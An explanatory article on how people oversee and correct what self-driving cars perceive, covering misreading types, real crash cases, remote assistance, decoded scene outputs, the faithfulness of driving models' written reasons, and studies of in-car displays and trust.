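# Human oversight and correction of what self-driving cars perceive

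## What is a car's scene representation, and who can correct it?

A self-driving car acts on an internal picture of its surroundings, which its software builds from sensor data and updates as the car moves. Human oversight of that picture means that people, in the car or working remotely, notice when it is wrong and either correct it or stop the car from acting on it. This includes oversight of driver-assistance systems in private cars, which need a person to watch the road constantly, and of driverless taxis, whose operators staff remote centres to answer requests for help.

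A car's internal picture of its surroundings is usually called its scene representation. It exists partly as numbers inside a neural network and partly as readable outputs, such as a list of nearby road users. A misreading is any safety-relevant difference between this representation and the real scene.

### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

Suppose a woman steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 13 metres a second, about 30 miles an hour. (The figures in this example are invented.)

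The car detects her through its sensors. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes what each type of sensor contributes. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, provides three-dimensional shape. Cameras capture details that depend on colour and text, such as traffic lights and street signs. Radar measures speed and still works in heavy rain or fog. So the car's first data about her are a cluster of laser returns, a patch of pixels and perhaps a faint radar echo.

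A neural network then turns these signals into features, which are long rows of numbers. *ExpertAD* (2025) describes a typical design in which an encoder merges the images from several cameras into features arranged as a bird's-eye view of the area, and later parts of the network use them to track objects and map the road. Nobody chose what each number stands for, so an engineer who printed out the woman's numbers would find no entry marked "pedestrian". Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* contrasts older systems, which stored attributes of each object that a programmer had picked, with a system in a 2024 Waymo paper, which computes an "object vector" whose format emerges in training.

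People can read the network's features only after a decoder, another part of the network, converts them into boxes, maps or text. One result is the object list, which now records the woman as a pedestrian 40 metres ahead and 4 metres to the right of the car's path, half a metre wide and walking left at 1.4 metres a second. Another is the occupancy grid, which divides the ground into small cells and gives each a probability of being occupied, say 0.95 where she is and 0.02 for the empty lane beside her. The grid doesn't need to classify what occupies a cell, so it can also include things the object list has no name for.

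The prediction stage then calculates that, at her present pace, the woman will be in the car's path in just under three seconds, and that the car will reach the same spot in about three. The planning stage chooses a path that slows the car over one that keeps its current speed, and the control stage turns that path into brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this sequence of perception, prediction, planning and control as the classical design, and lists easier debugging among its advantages.

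Newer systems can combine learned features with outputs that people can read. An end-to-end model is a single trained network that turns sensor data into a driving path, but *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that many influential ones still produce structured intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system that passes learned features between its components and also produces explicit objects, attributes and road elements, partly to check the safety of its own driving on the road. Such a car represents the woman both as numbers and as an entry in a list. A person can read only the list, but the planner may use both. Faithfulness is how closely the readable version matches what determines the car's driving, and it limits what anyone can achieve by checking the list.

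### Five kinds of misreading

The simplest error is a missed object, a real thing missing from the scene representation. For example, the detector may discard the weak signal from a cyclist wearing dark clothes at night, and the car then plans as if the lane were empty.

The reverse error is a phantom object, which the car detects where the road is clear. Feiler and Diermeyer (2021), in *The Perception Modification Concept to Free the Path of An Automated Vehicle*, list radar reflections off surfaces among the causes of such false detections. They separate these from real but harmless things that the software fails to interpret, such as packaging, small branches or a steaming gully cover. Failures to interpret real objects belong with the next kind of error.

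When the class is wrong, the software has detected an object but misidentified it. The best-documented case is the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when an Uber test car struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which reconstructed the car's record, radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four and a half seconds the class changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other", but never to pedestrian. At each change, the software discarded her tracking history. Without that history it mispredicted her path, mostly treating her as stationary. When a class lasted for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane like ordinary traffic. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before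 impact.

A car can also identify an object and its class correctly but get its condition wrong. This is a wrong state. School buses are the standard example, because other traffic must stop while their red lights flash and their stop arms are out. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for such a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. Here the wrong state came from the remote assistant, so human correction can also introduce errors.

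The last kind is a wrong prediction. In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. Several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured no one. Both cars ran the same faulty software, and Waymo began installing the fix nine days later.

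### Why fewer missed objects mean more phantom objects

A detector gives every candidate object a confidence score, and only candidates above a threshold set by its designers enter the object list. The scores of real objects and false detections overlap. For example, if a pedestrian half hidden by a parked van scores 0.35 and a stray radar reflection scores 0.40, any threshold low enough to keep the pedestrian also keeps the reflection.

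The table shows the effect over a stretch of driving with 1,000 real objects. All the numbers are invented.

| Confidence threshold | Missed objects | Phantom objects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 12 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 70 | 1 |

For any given detector, moving the threshold only trades missed objects for phantom objects, or the reverse. A better detector separates the scores of real objects from those of phantoms more clearly, so it can reduce both errors. Feiler and Diermeyer cite several methods that reduce phantom objects, for instance by checking how many sensors confirm a detection, but some phantoms persist. They hold that an automated car must not overlook relevant objects, since that can cause a crash, and that phantom objects will therefore keep occurring.

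Guarding against false alarms can delay a car's response even after it detects a hazard, as it did in Tempe. Uber's engineers worried that the test car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they had the software hold back its braking for one second after it detected an emergency, while it checked the hazard or the person at the wheel took over. The NTSB found that in the fatal crash, that second ran from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact.

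A phantom object in the lane tends to stop the car, which can then send for help. When the car misses an object, it doesn't stop, and the system gives no warning. This is called a silent failure, and it stays uncorrected unless somebody notices it unprompted. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, Philip Koopman, a researcher who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, says the real danger is a car that should have called for assistance and did not.

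### Who has to watch

The best-known answer comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. Two boundaries between these levels matter for oversight.

Up to Level 2, a human driver is responsible for watching the road. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it can recognise only some objects and events, and the driver has to recognise the rest. SAE's public chart, reprinted in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), includes the instruction "You must constantly supervise these support features". At Level 3, the system does all the driving under set conditions. The person in the driver's seat may stop supervising, but must respond when the system requests it or when something on the vehicle evidently breaks. At Level 4, the person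 no longer has to respond. If the system cannot continue, it brings the car to a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, by itself. Level 5 is the same, but without limits on where or when the car can drive.

From Level 3 upwards, the system monitors its own performance, and the standard makes no human responsible for noticing a silent failure. The levels also describe the manufacturer's intent, not measured performance. A car designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 during testing, even with an employee at the wheel who must step in when it errs. For reasons like this, Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that a level has "very little to do with how human operators are involved". He proposes asking who is supposed to notice the problem. A supervisor must notice it without being told, whereas a "decider" responds to prompts from the automation.

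Four roles are common in practice. One is the supervising driver, a customer using a Level 2 system. The driver sees the real road through the windscreen, often along with a display of what the software has detected, and can steer, brake or accelerate at any moment. The car keeps moving while the driver decides whether to step in, covering about 13 metres each second at 30 miles an hour.

A safety driver is trained and paid to do similar work in a test vehicle. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber required operators to keep their hands hovering above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, and to report odd behaviour through a tablet. Operators could disengage the system by touching the controls or pressing a red knob. Before the crash, the software did not alert the operator when it began the one-second hold on braking, although the design relied on the operator to recognise the hazard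 and act.

The passenger of a driverless car has no part in the driving and sees only as much of the car's scene representation as a screen shows, if there is one. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, mocked up windscreen displays for detection, prediction and planning, with coloured highlights on detected people and vehicles, circles above pedestrians to indicate whether they were about to cross, and arrows for planned movement. Passengers can do little about what they see. Under the SAE definitions, they may request a stop or ask the system to disengage, but the system may delay disengaging and keeps driving until it does.

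Remote assistants work from camera images and other sensor data that the car transmits. When the automation meets a situation it cannot manage, they give it information or advice while the car continues to drive itself. Steering or braking from afar is a separate activity called remote driving. In an example from SAE International, a car stops for an object that appears too large to drive over. The assistant sees on the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. Because the car waits, most of the time pressure is removed, but only for misreadings that lead it to ask for help.

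According to Koopman, the robotaxi industry holds that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety because the car remains in charge. He disagrees, arguing that an assistant whose answer changes what the car does shares responsibility for the result, and that the car would have no reason to ask if the answer changed nothing. The Austin school bus case is hard to reconcile with the industry's view.

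### Where a correction can enter

A person can intervene at four points in the chain: perception, prediction, path and control. *Survey on Teleoperation Concepts for Automated Vehicles* (Majstorović, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) sorts the published methods for remote operators into six groups by the part of the chain each one replaces or interacts with.

At the perception point, the person corrects what the car takes to be there. They can tell it, for example, that the obstacle is a bag, or use perception modification, in which a remote person edits the object list or occupancy grid. A correction to prediction would leave the objects unchanged but alter what the car expects them to do, for example that a delivery van with its hazard lights on will stay put. None of the six groups in the survey acts on prediction alone, so for an error like the one with the towed pickup, the person would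 have to intervene earlier or later in the chain.

A more familiar kind of correction changes the car's path. The operator clicks waypoints on a map or picks one of several routes that the software suggests. The NTSB reports that after a collision in Santa Monica, a Waymo remote assistant gave the car directions for moving to the curb. At the control point, a person steers and brakes, either from the driver's seat (a takeover) or from elsewhere (remote driving).

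The point at which a person intervenes matters because everything before it stays the same. Feiler and Diermeyer observe that a planner usually searches all the free space around the car, so if it misses an obvious path, the fault probably lies in perception. They doubt that drawing a route for the car will then get it moving. Majstorović and colleagues explain that a car given waypoints still plans around whatever it perceives, so a phantom object can keep blocking its way. A person who takes over the controls can drive around the error, but must then do all the seeing and steering, and a remote driver must do so over a delayed video link.

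A takeover therefore overrides the result of a misreading but does not correct the scene representation. In Tempe, the operator disengaged the system by taking the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the system's last recorded classification of the woman was still "bicycle". Even a timely takeover does not indicate which object the software got wrong. If the driver turns the automation back on with that object still ahead, the software can misread it again.

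## How is a learned scene representation made readable to people?

Developers can decode a car's learned features into boxes and maps. They can also produce heatmaps, written reasons and confidence estimates. These outputs differ in how closely they are tied to the way the car drives.

### Boxes, lanes and occupancy

Many decoders start from a bird's-eye-view feature map, a grid over the ground around the car. Each cell covers perhaps half a metre of road and holds a few hundred numbers. To fill the grid from camera images, the network must match each part of an image to a place on the ground. Some designs estimate each pixel's distance and project its features onto the grid. Others use the cameras' known positions to calculate where each cell's patch of ground appears in the images, then collect the features found there.

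Several decoders can share this map. To find objects, many systems use queries, learned vectors that each gather information about one possible object. In *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025), a decoder turns each object query into a position, size, orientation and velocity, and the network outputs map elements as polylines (chains of short straight segments). An occupancy decoder has a simpler task because it produces only one probability per cell.

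Decoders learn from labelled examples. For occupancy, the labels mark which cells really contained something, often according to lidar. A common training loss for one cell is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here p is the predicted probability that the cell is occupied, and y is 1 if it is occupied and 0 if it is free. If a pedestrian is standing in the cell, a prediction of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05, while 0.02 gives about 3.9. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all cells, so a confident mistake counts far more than a hesitant one.

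In joint training, those adjustments extend past the decoder to the shared features. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the combined objective as L = L_perception + βL_planning, where β sets the weight of the planning error. Training the model to produce readable outputs therefore changes the features the planner uses, often for the better. *PRIX* (2025) reports that a camera-only planner scored 70.4 on a driving benchmark when trained on planning alone, and 82.3 after its developers added a first perception task.

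The benefit of training on perception tasks can shrink when the features are already good. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) tested a planner that also learned from large pretrained vision models. Removing the perception tasks lowered the planner's score only from 89.3 to 89.1 with the best choice of vision model, but from 88.8 to 86.4 with the worst. So a decoder can be useful in training even if the planner never uses its output on the road.

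### End-to-end models with and without a readable middle

UniAD, a research system from 2023, is the standard example of an end-to-end model with readable intermediate outputs. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, it marked a turning point because it organised detection, tracking, mapping, prediction and occupancy around the final plan. The tasks form a chain, and an engineer can inspect the decoded output of each one. But the later stages work mainly from the learned vectors behind the decoded boxes, so the boxes an engineer sees are not quite what the planner receives.

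Later designs changed the layout. According to *GGDriver* (2026), VAD describes the scene with vectors, PARA-Drive runs the tasks in parallel, and SparseDrive uses a sparse pipeline that concentrates on individual objects and map elements. The parallel layout matters for oversight because, if the detector and the planner both start from the shared features and neither uses the other's output, an engineer can switch off the detector without changing the path.

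Some recent planners produce no list of objects for people to read. *NTR* (2026) calls them perception-free, because their developers drop the detection and mapping tasks and feed image features directly to the planner, in some cases after compressing them. *Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents DrivoR, which compresses the camera features, generates candidate paths and scores each one for qualities such as safety and efficiency. An engineer can read those scores, but a low safety score doesn't identify the object that makes a path dangerous.

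Other developers have kept perception but made it selective. VeteranAD (*Perception in Plan*, 2025) directs its perception to the regions around candidate paths. Xiaomi-Drive-o1 (*DriveFoundry*, 2026) has separate modules for perception and for causes, and adjusts how much of each it runs for the current decision. The information a person could read from such a system may therefore vary from moment to moment.

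### Heatmaps

A saliency map is a heatmap over the camera image that marks the parts with the most influence on an output. One way to make it is to calculate how much the planned speed would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Another is to cover a patch of the image and run the network again. If covering a cyclist raises the planned speed from 4 to 9 metres a second and covering a tree changes it by 0.1, the cyclist appears bright and the tree dark. (These figures are invented.)

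Attention maps take less computation, because they display weights that many networks already compute when they combine information from different parts of an image. A high weight means that the network drew on that region at one step. Later steps may discard that information, so attention is weaker evidence of influence than covering the region and measuring the result. *GGDriver* gathers image details separately for each candidate path, so there is no single map of the regions it used.

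Both kinds of heatmap show which parts of an image matter to the network, but not what it takes them to be. A bright patch over a cyclist could appear whether the network represents her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or a parked motorbike. Heatmaps also leave out inputs other than images, which can have more influence than the image itself. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, studied a small planner that uses one camera, the intended route and the car's recent motion. They split its features into components with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each set of features with only a few active components. They then ran 9,000 images with six combinations of route and past motion. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the components, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%.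 The rest came from route and motion. These shares depend on which routes and motions the researchers used, but a heatmap for this planner would leave out much of what determines its features.

### Driving models that write out reasons

Wayve, a British developer, introduced LINGO-1 in 2023, a model that commented on driving but did not control the car. In 2024, LINGO-2 produced both commentary and a driving path. Models like LINGO-2 are called vision-language-action models because they take in images and produce both text and actions.

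*Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the two parts of Nvidia's Alpamayo, the best-studied recent example. A vision-language model takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt, then writes a short "chain of causation", such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side." A second network, the action expert, produces the car's path. Each of its layers uses the stored values from the corresponding layer of the vision-language model, including those for the images and the sentence. Information about the truck can therefore affect the path through the sentence or directly from the images.

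The two parts have separate training objectives. The language model learns to reproduce a reference explanation. The action expert learns by flow matching, which starts with a recorded driving action a and random noise ε and mixes them in proportions set by a number t between 0 and 1:

z = (1 − t)ε + ta

The network takes z as input and learns to predict a − ε, the direction from the noise to the recorded action. On the road, it starts from noise and follows its predictions until it has a path. Neither objective directly rewards agreement between the sentence and the path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes an additional stage of reinforcement learning that rewards the model for reasoning consistent with its driving.

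Language is optional in some newer designs. In *DRIFT* (2026), a smaller module learns from a language model to produce vectors like those from the language model's commentary. The planner can use either source, so developers can remove the language model or run it only occasionally without affecting driving performance. Between runs, the latest sentence would describe an earlier moment while the planner used the smaller module's vectors.

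In *Hint-AD*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) criticise explanations that are not grounded in a driving system's intermediate outputs, and their method aligns the text with those outputs. The text then describes the decoded scene more accurately, but this does not show whether the car's path depends on that scene.

### Confidence and calibration

A detector's confidence scores and the probabilities in an occupancy grid could help a person decide what to check first. This works only if the scores and probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often the system is right.

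Suppose a detector assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 detections. If it is well calibrated, about 900 of them are real objects. If only 780 are real, the detector is overconfident by 12 percentage points. If it also assigns 0.6 to another 500 detections and 330 of them (66%) are real, it is underconfident by 6 points on those. The average gap over all 1,500 detections, called the expected calibration error, is 10 points. Developers can reduce it after training by rescaling the scores to fit a separate set of labelled scenes.

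Scores that are accurate on average can still be badly wrong in some conditions. For example, a detector might give 1,000 detections a score of 0.9, with 800 of them from daytime driving and 200 from night driving. If 760 of the daytime detections and 140 of the night detections are real, the overall rate is 90%, which matches the score, but the rate at night is only 70%. Calibration of an object list also doesn't account for objects that never received a score, so a perfectly calibrated detector can still miss a cyclist. An occupancy grid is better in this respect because it assigns a probability even to cells that look empty.

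Using uncertainty estimates to drive is harder than displaying them. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* lists uncertainty-aware planning among the field's open problems. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Elluswamy, called it "really hard" to carry uncertainties from perception through the rest of a modular system, and gave this as one reason for moving to a single network. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026), he said engineers can technically pass probability distributions between modules, but he doubts this works well in practice.

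### Does the path depend on the decoded picture?

The decoded picture and the path often come from the same features, so they can agree without one causing the other. If the features for a pedestrian feed both a detector and a planner, the screen shows a box and the car brakes, so the box seems to explain the braking. *CausalVAD* (2026) treats bird's-eye-view features as a common cause of this kind. Gagvani and colleagues make the related point that readable outputs such as occupancy help show what people can extract from the features but do not identify which features the planner uses to choose a path.

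*Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes a test car at Motional, a robotaxi developer, that consistently stopped for a cyclist. The car's perception system detected the cyclist correctly, but Motional found that the experimental learned planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist. A separate safety backup was braking the car. An observer who saw only the accurate object list and the car stopping every time would have wrongly concluded that the planner was responding to the cyclist.

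*Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, which inserts a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", into the middle of the planner. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the last part of the planner must then use those concepts to choose a path. This design ties the explanation to the decision, and Tomov says it reduces driving performance by less than 1%. However, it doesn't guarantee that each concept has the right name. If the "close to cyclist" component also responded to parked scooters, it would still influence the path, but its label would mislead people.

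For ordinary planners, researchers can remove an intermediate output and see how planning changes. *MAP* (2025) disabled the outputs of several perception and prediction modules in an end-to-end baseline, and planning became only marginally worse. The paper suggests that the original design may not have used those outputs effectively. According to *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026), the PARA-Drive study similarly found that planning is more sensitive to some modules than to others, and that developers can remove some without losing driving performance. However, an average score may miss rare but dangerous effects. The final MAP system, which has no tracking, motion prediction or occupancy modules, did relatively poorly on collisions, and the paper suggests that this is mainly because it lacks those modules.

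*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered internal predictions instead of removing them. The experimenters shifted a model's features so that a simple decoder predicted a different movement for a nearby vehicle, then checked whether the car's own decoded plan changed. The plan changed in 36 of 59 cases for one model, 37 of 58 for a second and 40 of 64 for a third, or about 62% overall. This is good evidence that such predictions can affect planning. The other 38% are harder to interpret, because a different movement by another vehicle doesn't always call for a different plan.

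### Does the path depend on the written reason?

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model chose its action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. Under their strict definition, reasoning is faithful only if replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" in the text produces a right turn, and the camera images cannot bypass the text to restore the original path. Alpamayo's design allows the images to bypass the text.

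Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. They edited the written reasons of four models, left the camera images unchanged and measured how far the planned path moved. Some edits deleted the text or replaced it with meaningless filler. Others changed its meaning, for example by turning "nudge left" into "nudge right" or inserting a decision from another scene. Even harmless rewording can move the path, so they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase. They also blanked the cameras for comparison.

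The table gives the average path shift in metres for two of the edits and for blanked cameras. The ORION results come from 799 scenes and the others from 349 driving events.

| Model | Reason deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 | 0.26 | 2.58 |
| ORION | 0.18 | −0.02 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 3.24 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 3.28 |

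For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of text mattered more than its meaning. Rewriting ORION's decision had no more effect than a paraphrase. For Alpamayo-1.5, by contrast, deleting its sentence did almost nothing, but contradicting it moved the path by 0.64 metres, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras.

Manalu and colleagues call this coupling weak, and it is weak compared with the effect of blanking every camera, though that is an extreme comparison. Rewriting the decision still moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by about 2.1 metres, more than half the width of a typical lane. The sentence influences the path somewhat, but far too little for a reader to treat it as a full account of the decision. The only difference between the two Alpamayo models is that version 1.5 received reinforcement learning, so the extra training is a likely reason it responds more consistently to meaning.

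The researchers also checked whether unedited reasons matched the models' own paths. When AutoVLA's text specified left or right, the path ended on that side in 187 of 202 scenes in the larger set. Alpamayo-1.5 matched in only 71 of 155 scenes and Alpamayo-R1 in 59 of 121, no better than chance. Some mismatches may arise because the measure uses the side on which the path ends. On a road that curves right, a car can move slightly left around an obstacle and still finish to the right of where it started. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) identifies this kind of difficulty as an obstacle to checking reasons while a car drives, because the text often describes actions relative to the scene, while the path is a list of coordinates.

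In a third experiment, Manalu and colleagues erased from the camera images the object that a model had named as its reason, such as a stopped truck. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which shows that the reasons respond to the scene. But the new path didn't always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's explanation changed from nudging right to nudging left while its path stayed about the same.

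Other studies, using different methods, also find that a model that explains a scene well won't necessarily drive well in it. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about which parts of a scene affected the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% of questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. Across models, accuracy on these questions was not statistically correlated with accuracy in predicting paths for the changed scenes.

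Foutter and colleagues compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 samples, and a person judged whether each explanation fitted the scene. Paths often improved even when the explanation stayed the same or got worse. They then trained a planner with rewards for explanations that fitted the scene, the stated decision and the path. Its faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the leading alignment method and 18% higher than with training on path error alone, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly to rare altered scenes as a leading model. But the score measures consistency, which they show is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, because a model could write a consistent explanation and still compute its path some other way.

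### What developers say about their own systems

The strongest claim comes from Motional, where Tomov writes that CW-Net's concepts "are directly determining driving behavior" and contrasts them with natural-language explanations that may not be accurate. The claim applies to an experimental planner, and the cyclist case shows that a backup system can still determine what the car does.

NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers* (2026), a marketing page, presents Alpamayo's visible logic traces, the written reasons for its decisions, as a way for developers to inspect and validate those decisions and meet safety standards. Manalu and colleagues' results count against using the traces for validation without separately testing whether they influence the path.

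Waymo uses explicit objects partly for safety checks, but also as input to its driving network. A slide in Tsui (2026), *ML at Waymo*, lists objects, learned features and text rationales among the inputs to the network that produces driving actions. Waymo also describes a separate layer in the car that verifies the paths this network generates. A listed object could therefore matter even when the path came mainly from learned features. Waymo does not state how much the path depends on each input, or report how the path changes when engineers remove the objects or the rationales.

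Tesla gives its readable outputs a smaller role. In his 2025 talk, Elluswamy said the car no longer does explicit perception of things like vehicles and road boundaries. Engineers can prompt the same network for occupancy, objects, traffic lights or an explanation in words, but he said only the control actions matter in the car and "Everything else is auxiliary", though the auxiliary outputs can help the network predict the right actions. By 2026 he described them as "reasoning traces that help produce the correct action", which engineers can use to find out what the network failed to understand. That use assumes the traces are closely linked to the car's actions, and he presented no measurements of that link in either talk.

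## Do displays of what the car perceives help people spot its mistakes?

Engineers can decode a car's features in many ways, but drivers and passengers see only what the manufacturer puts on a screen. Researchers have tested such displays for more than a decade. Most experiments measured either trust or how well people felt they understood the car, and a few measured takeovers. These measures are poor substitutes for testing whether someone looking at the display notices that it is wrong.

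### What current cars show

A Tesla's centre screen shows a computer-drawn model of the car among lane lines, vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, with a line for the planned path. The software draws each road user from a stock of ready-made shapes, so an unusual object may appear as the nearest match or not at all. The drawing doesn't show how certain each detection is or which objects affect the path. Tesla's head of AI describes the network's readable outputs as auxiliary, so a correct drawing is only weak evidence that the car will respond to everything in it.

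Waymo's rider screen shows a similar drawing of the street, the route, and short messages about what the car is doing, such as waiting for a pedestrian. The drawing is simplified for passengers, who have no duty to check it. If a scooter by the kerb isn't on the screen, a passenger can't tell whether the car missed it or Waymo's designers left out that kind of detail.

Li Auto, a Chinese carmaker, offers a view closer to an engineer's. It combines a heatmap of the camera image with possible paths and text from a vision-language model. The heatmap doesn't show what the software takes each object to be. The text helps a driver check the car only if it influences the path, and Manalu and colleagues found that this influence was weak in the models they tested.

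Experimental displays usually show more of the software's errors than these products do. In *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021) tested a tablet display inspired by the screens in Tesla and Mercedes cars, and an overlay that coloured objects on the windscreen. They assumed that if an object was missing from a display, people would conclude that the car had not detected it. That conclusion would often be wrong on a simplified commercial screen. In their 2022 study, Colley and colleagues doubted that manufacturers would show customers the raw output, because it would also reveal the software's inadequacies.

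### Trust depends on the display as well as the car

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the car can do. A display that raises trust in a weak detector is harmful because people tend to watch automation less when they trust it more.

Some early studies treated higher trust mainly as a benefit. *To See or Not To See* (Ekman, Johansson and Sochor, 2016) tested three displays of recognised objects in a "Wizard of Oz" car, in which a hidden person plays the part of the automation. It found that such displays can raise trust and that people prefer a moderate amount of information. *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (Häuslschmid, von Bülow and colleagues, 2017) compared a chauffeur avatar, a miniature model of the surroundings and the car's ordinary indicators on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's forward view. The miniature model raised trust most. Neither finding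 shows whether the extra trust was deserved.

In the 2021 study, Colley's group ran two experiments using semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel to a class, such as vehicle or pedestrian, and colours it accordingly. In the first, 32 people watched 50-second videos of a simulated ride in which the software coloured every object perfectly. Average trust was 4.29 without colouring and 5.17 with the full windscreen overlay, a difference just short of statistical significance. In the second, 41 people watched real city footage with and without an overlay. This overlay came from a working neural network, and it flickered and contained mistakes. Average trust was 3.31 without the overlay and 3.32 with it.

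In the second experiment, people on average rated the car's ability to recognise objects higher with the flawed overlay than without any overlay. The many correct detections may have impressed them more than the errors worried them. One person had a less typical reaction, the one the researchers hoped for, and wrote that the overlay had made them realise "how bad the recognition still works" and that they had trusted the car more without it.

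The 2022 study produced the opposite result for a different kind of overlay. Colley and colleagues showed 216 people the same city ride with one of eight combinations of detection, prediction and planning graphics, including none. People who saw the predictions rated the car's recognition of pedestrians 4.51 out of 7, compared with 5.65 among people who didn't. They also rated its steering lower, although the car drove identically in every video. Showing the planned path lowered trust from 3.54 to 3.11 out of 5.

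Colley and colleagues interpret the higher ratings without graphics as overtrust. That may be right, but they didn't compare anyone's rating with the software's actual error rate. People also rated the display as more cluttered with the prediction graphics (4.16 out of 7) than without them (2.53). Their lower opinion of the car could reflect dislike of the display as much as a better understanding of the software.

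Repeated exposure can raise trust even when the display keeps making mistakes. In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2025), 50 people watched eight-minute videos of a city commute twice a day for three days. An overlay coloured the road users and signs that a network had detected, and icons above pedestrians showed whether they were likely to cross. Trust rose from 3.43 out of 5 on the first day to 3.92 on the third, and people also felt safer. But nobody watched the same rides without the overlay, so the increase could have come from watching six uneventful journeys. If so, the participants were learning that the car didn't crash, which is little evidence of how often it misread the scene.

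Revealing the car's errors can also make people anxious. In *A transparency paradox* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025), 39 people rode as passengers in a virtual-reality driving simulator and heard spoken explanations of the car's actions. Some explanations were vague enough to hide every detection error. Others were specific and could reveal that the car had misclassified a road user, such as mistaking a van for a bus. Anxiety rose when specific explanations revealed errors, but the vague explanations didn't make passengers feel safer than specific ones that exposed only a few errors. For a passenger who can't intervene, hearing about a harmless mix-up may cause worry and bring no benefit. The information is more useful to a supervising driver, since a car that misidentifies vans may misidentify other things.

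### Feeling informed and being informed

Many of these studies also measured situation awareness, which means perceiving what is nearby, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. The usual questionnaire asks people to rate their own awareness and combines the answers as follows:

situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

Demand is how much attention the situation seems to require, and supply is how much the person feels able to give. Suppose a viewer's answers add up to 15 for understanding, 14 for demand and 20 for supply. The score is 15 − 14 + 20 = 21, whether or not the viewer saw a cyclist that the car failed to detect.

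The windscreen overlay in the 2021 study raised the average score on this measure from 16.6 to 21.0 on real footage. The 2022 study found no significant differences between its eight groups, and Jansen and colleagues found no change over three days. So seeing more of what the car perceives doesn't reliably even make people feel better informed.

Objective test results can differ from self-ratings. *Information Presentation in Takeover Requests* (2021) tested different ways of presenting information when a car hands back control. *Effect of System Capability Verification on Conflict, Trust, and Behavior* (Woide, Colley and colleagues, 2022) reports that the extra information in that study improved people's own ratings but did not significantly improve their objective situation awareness.

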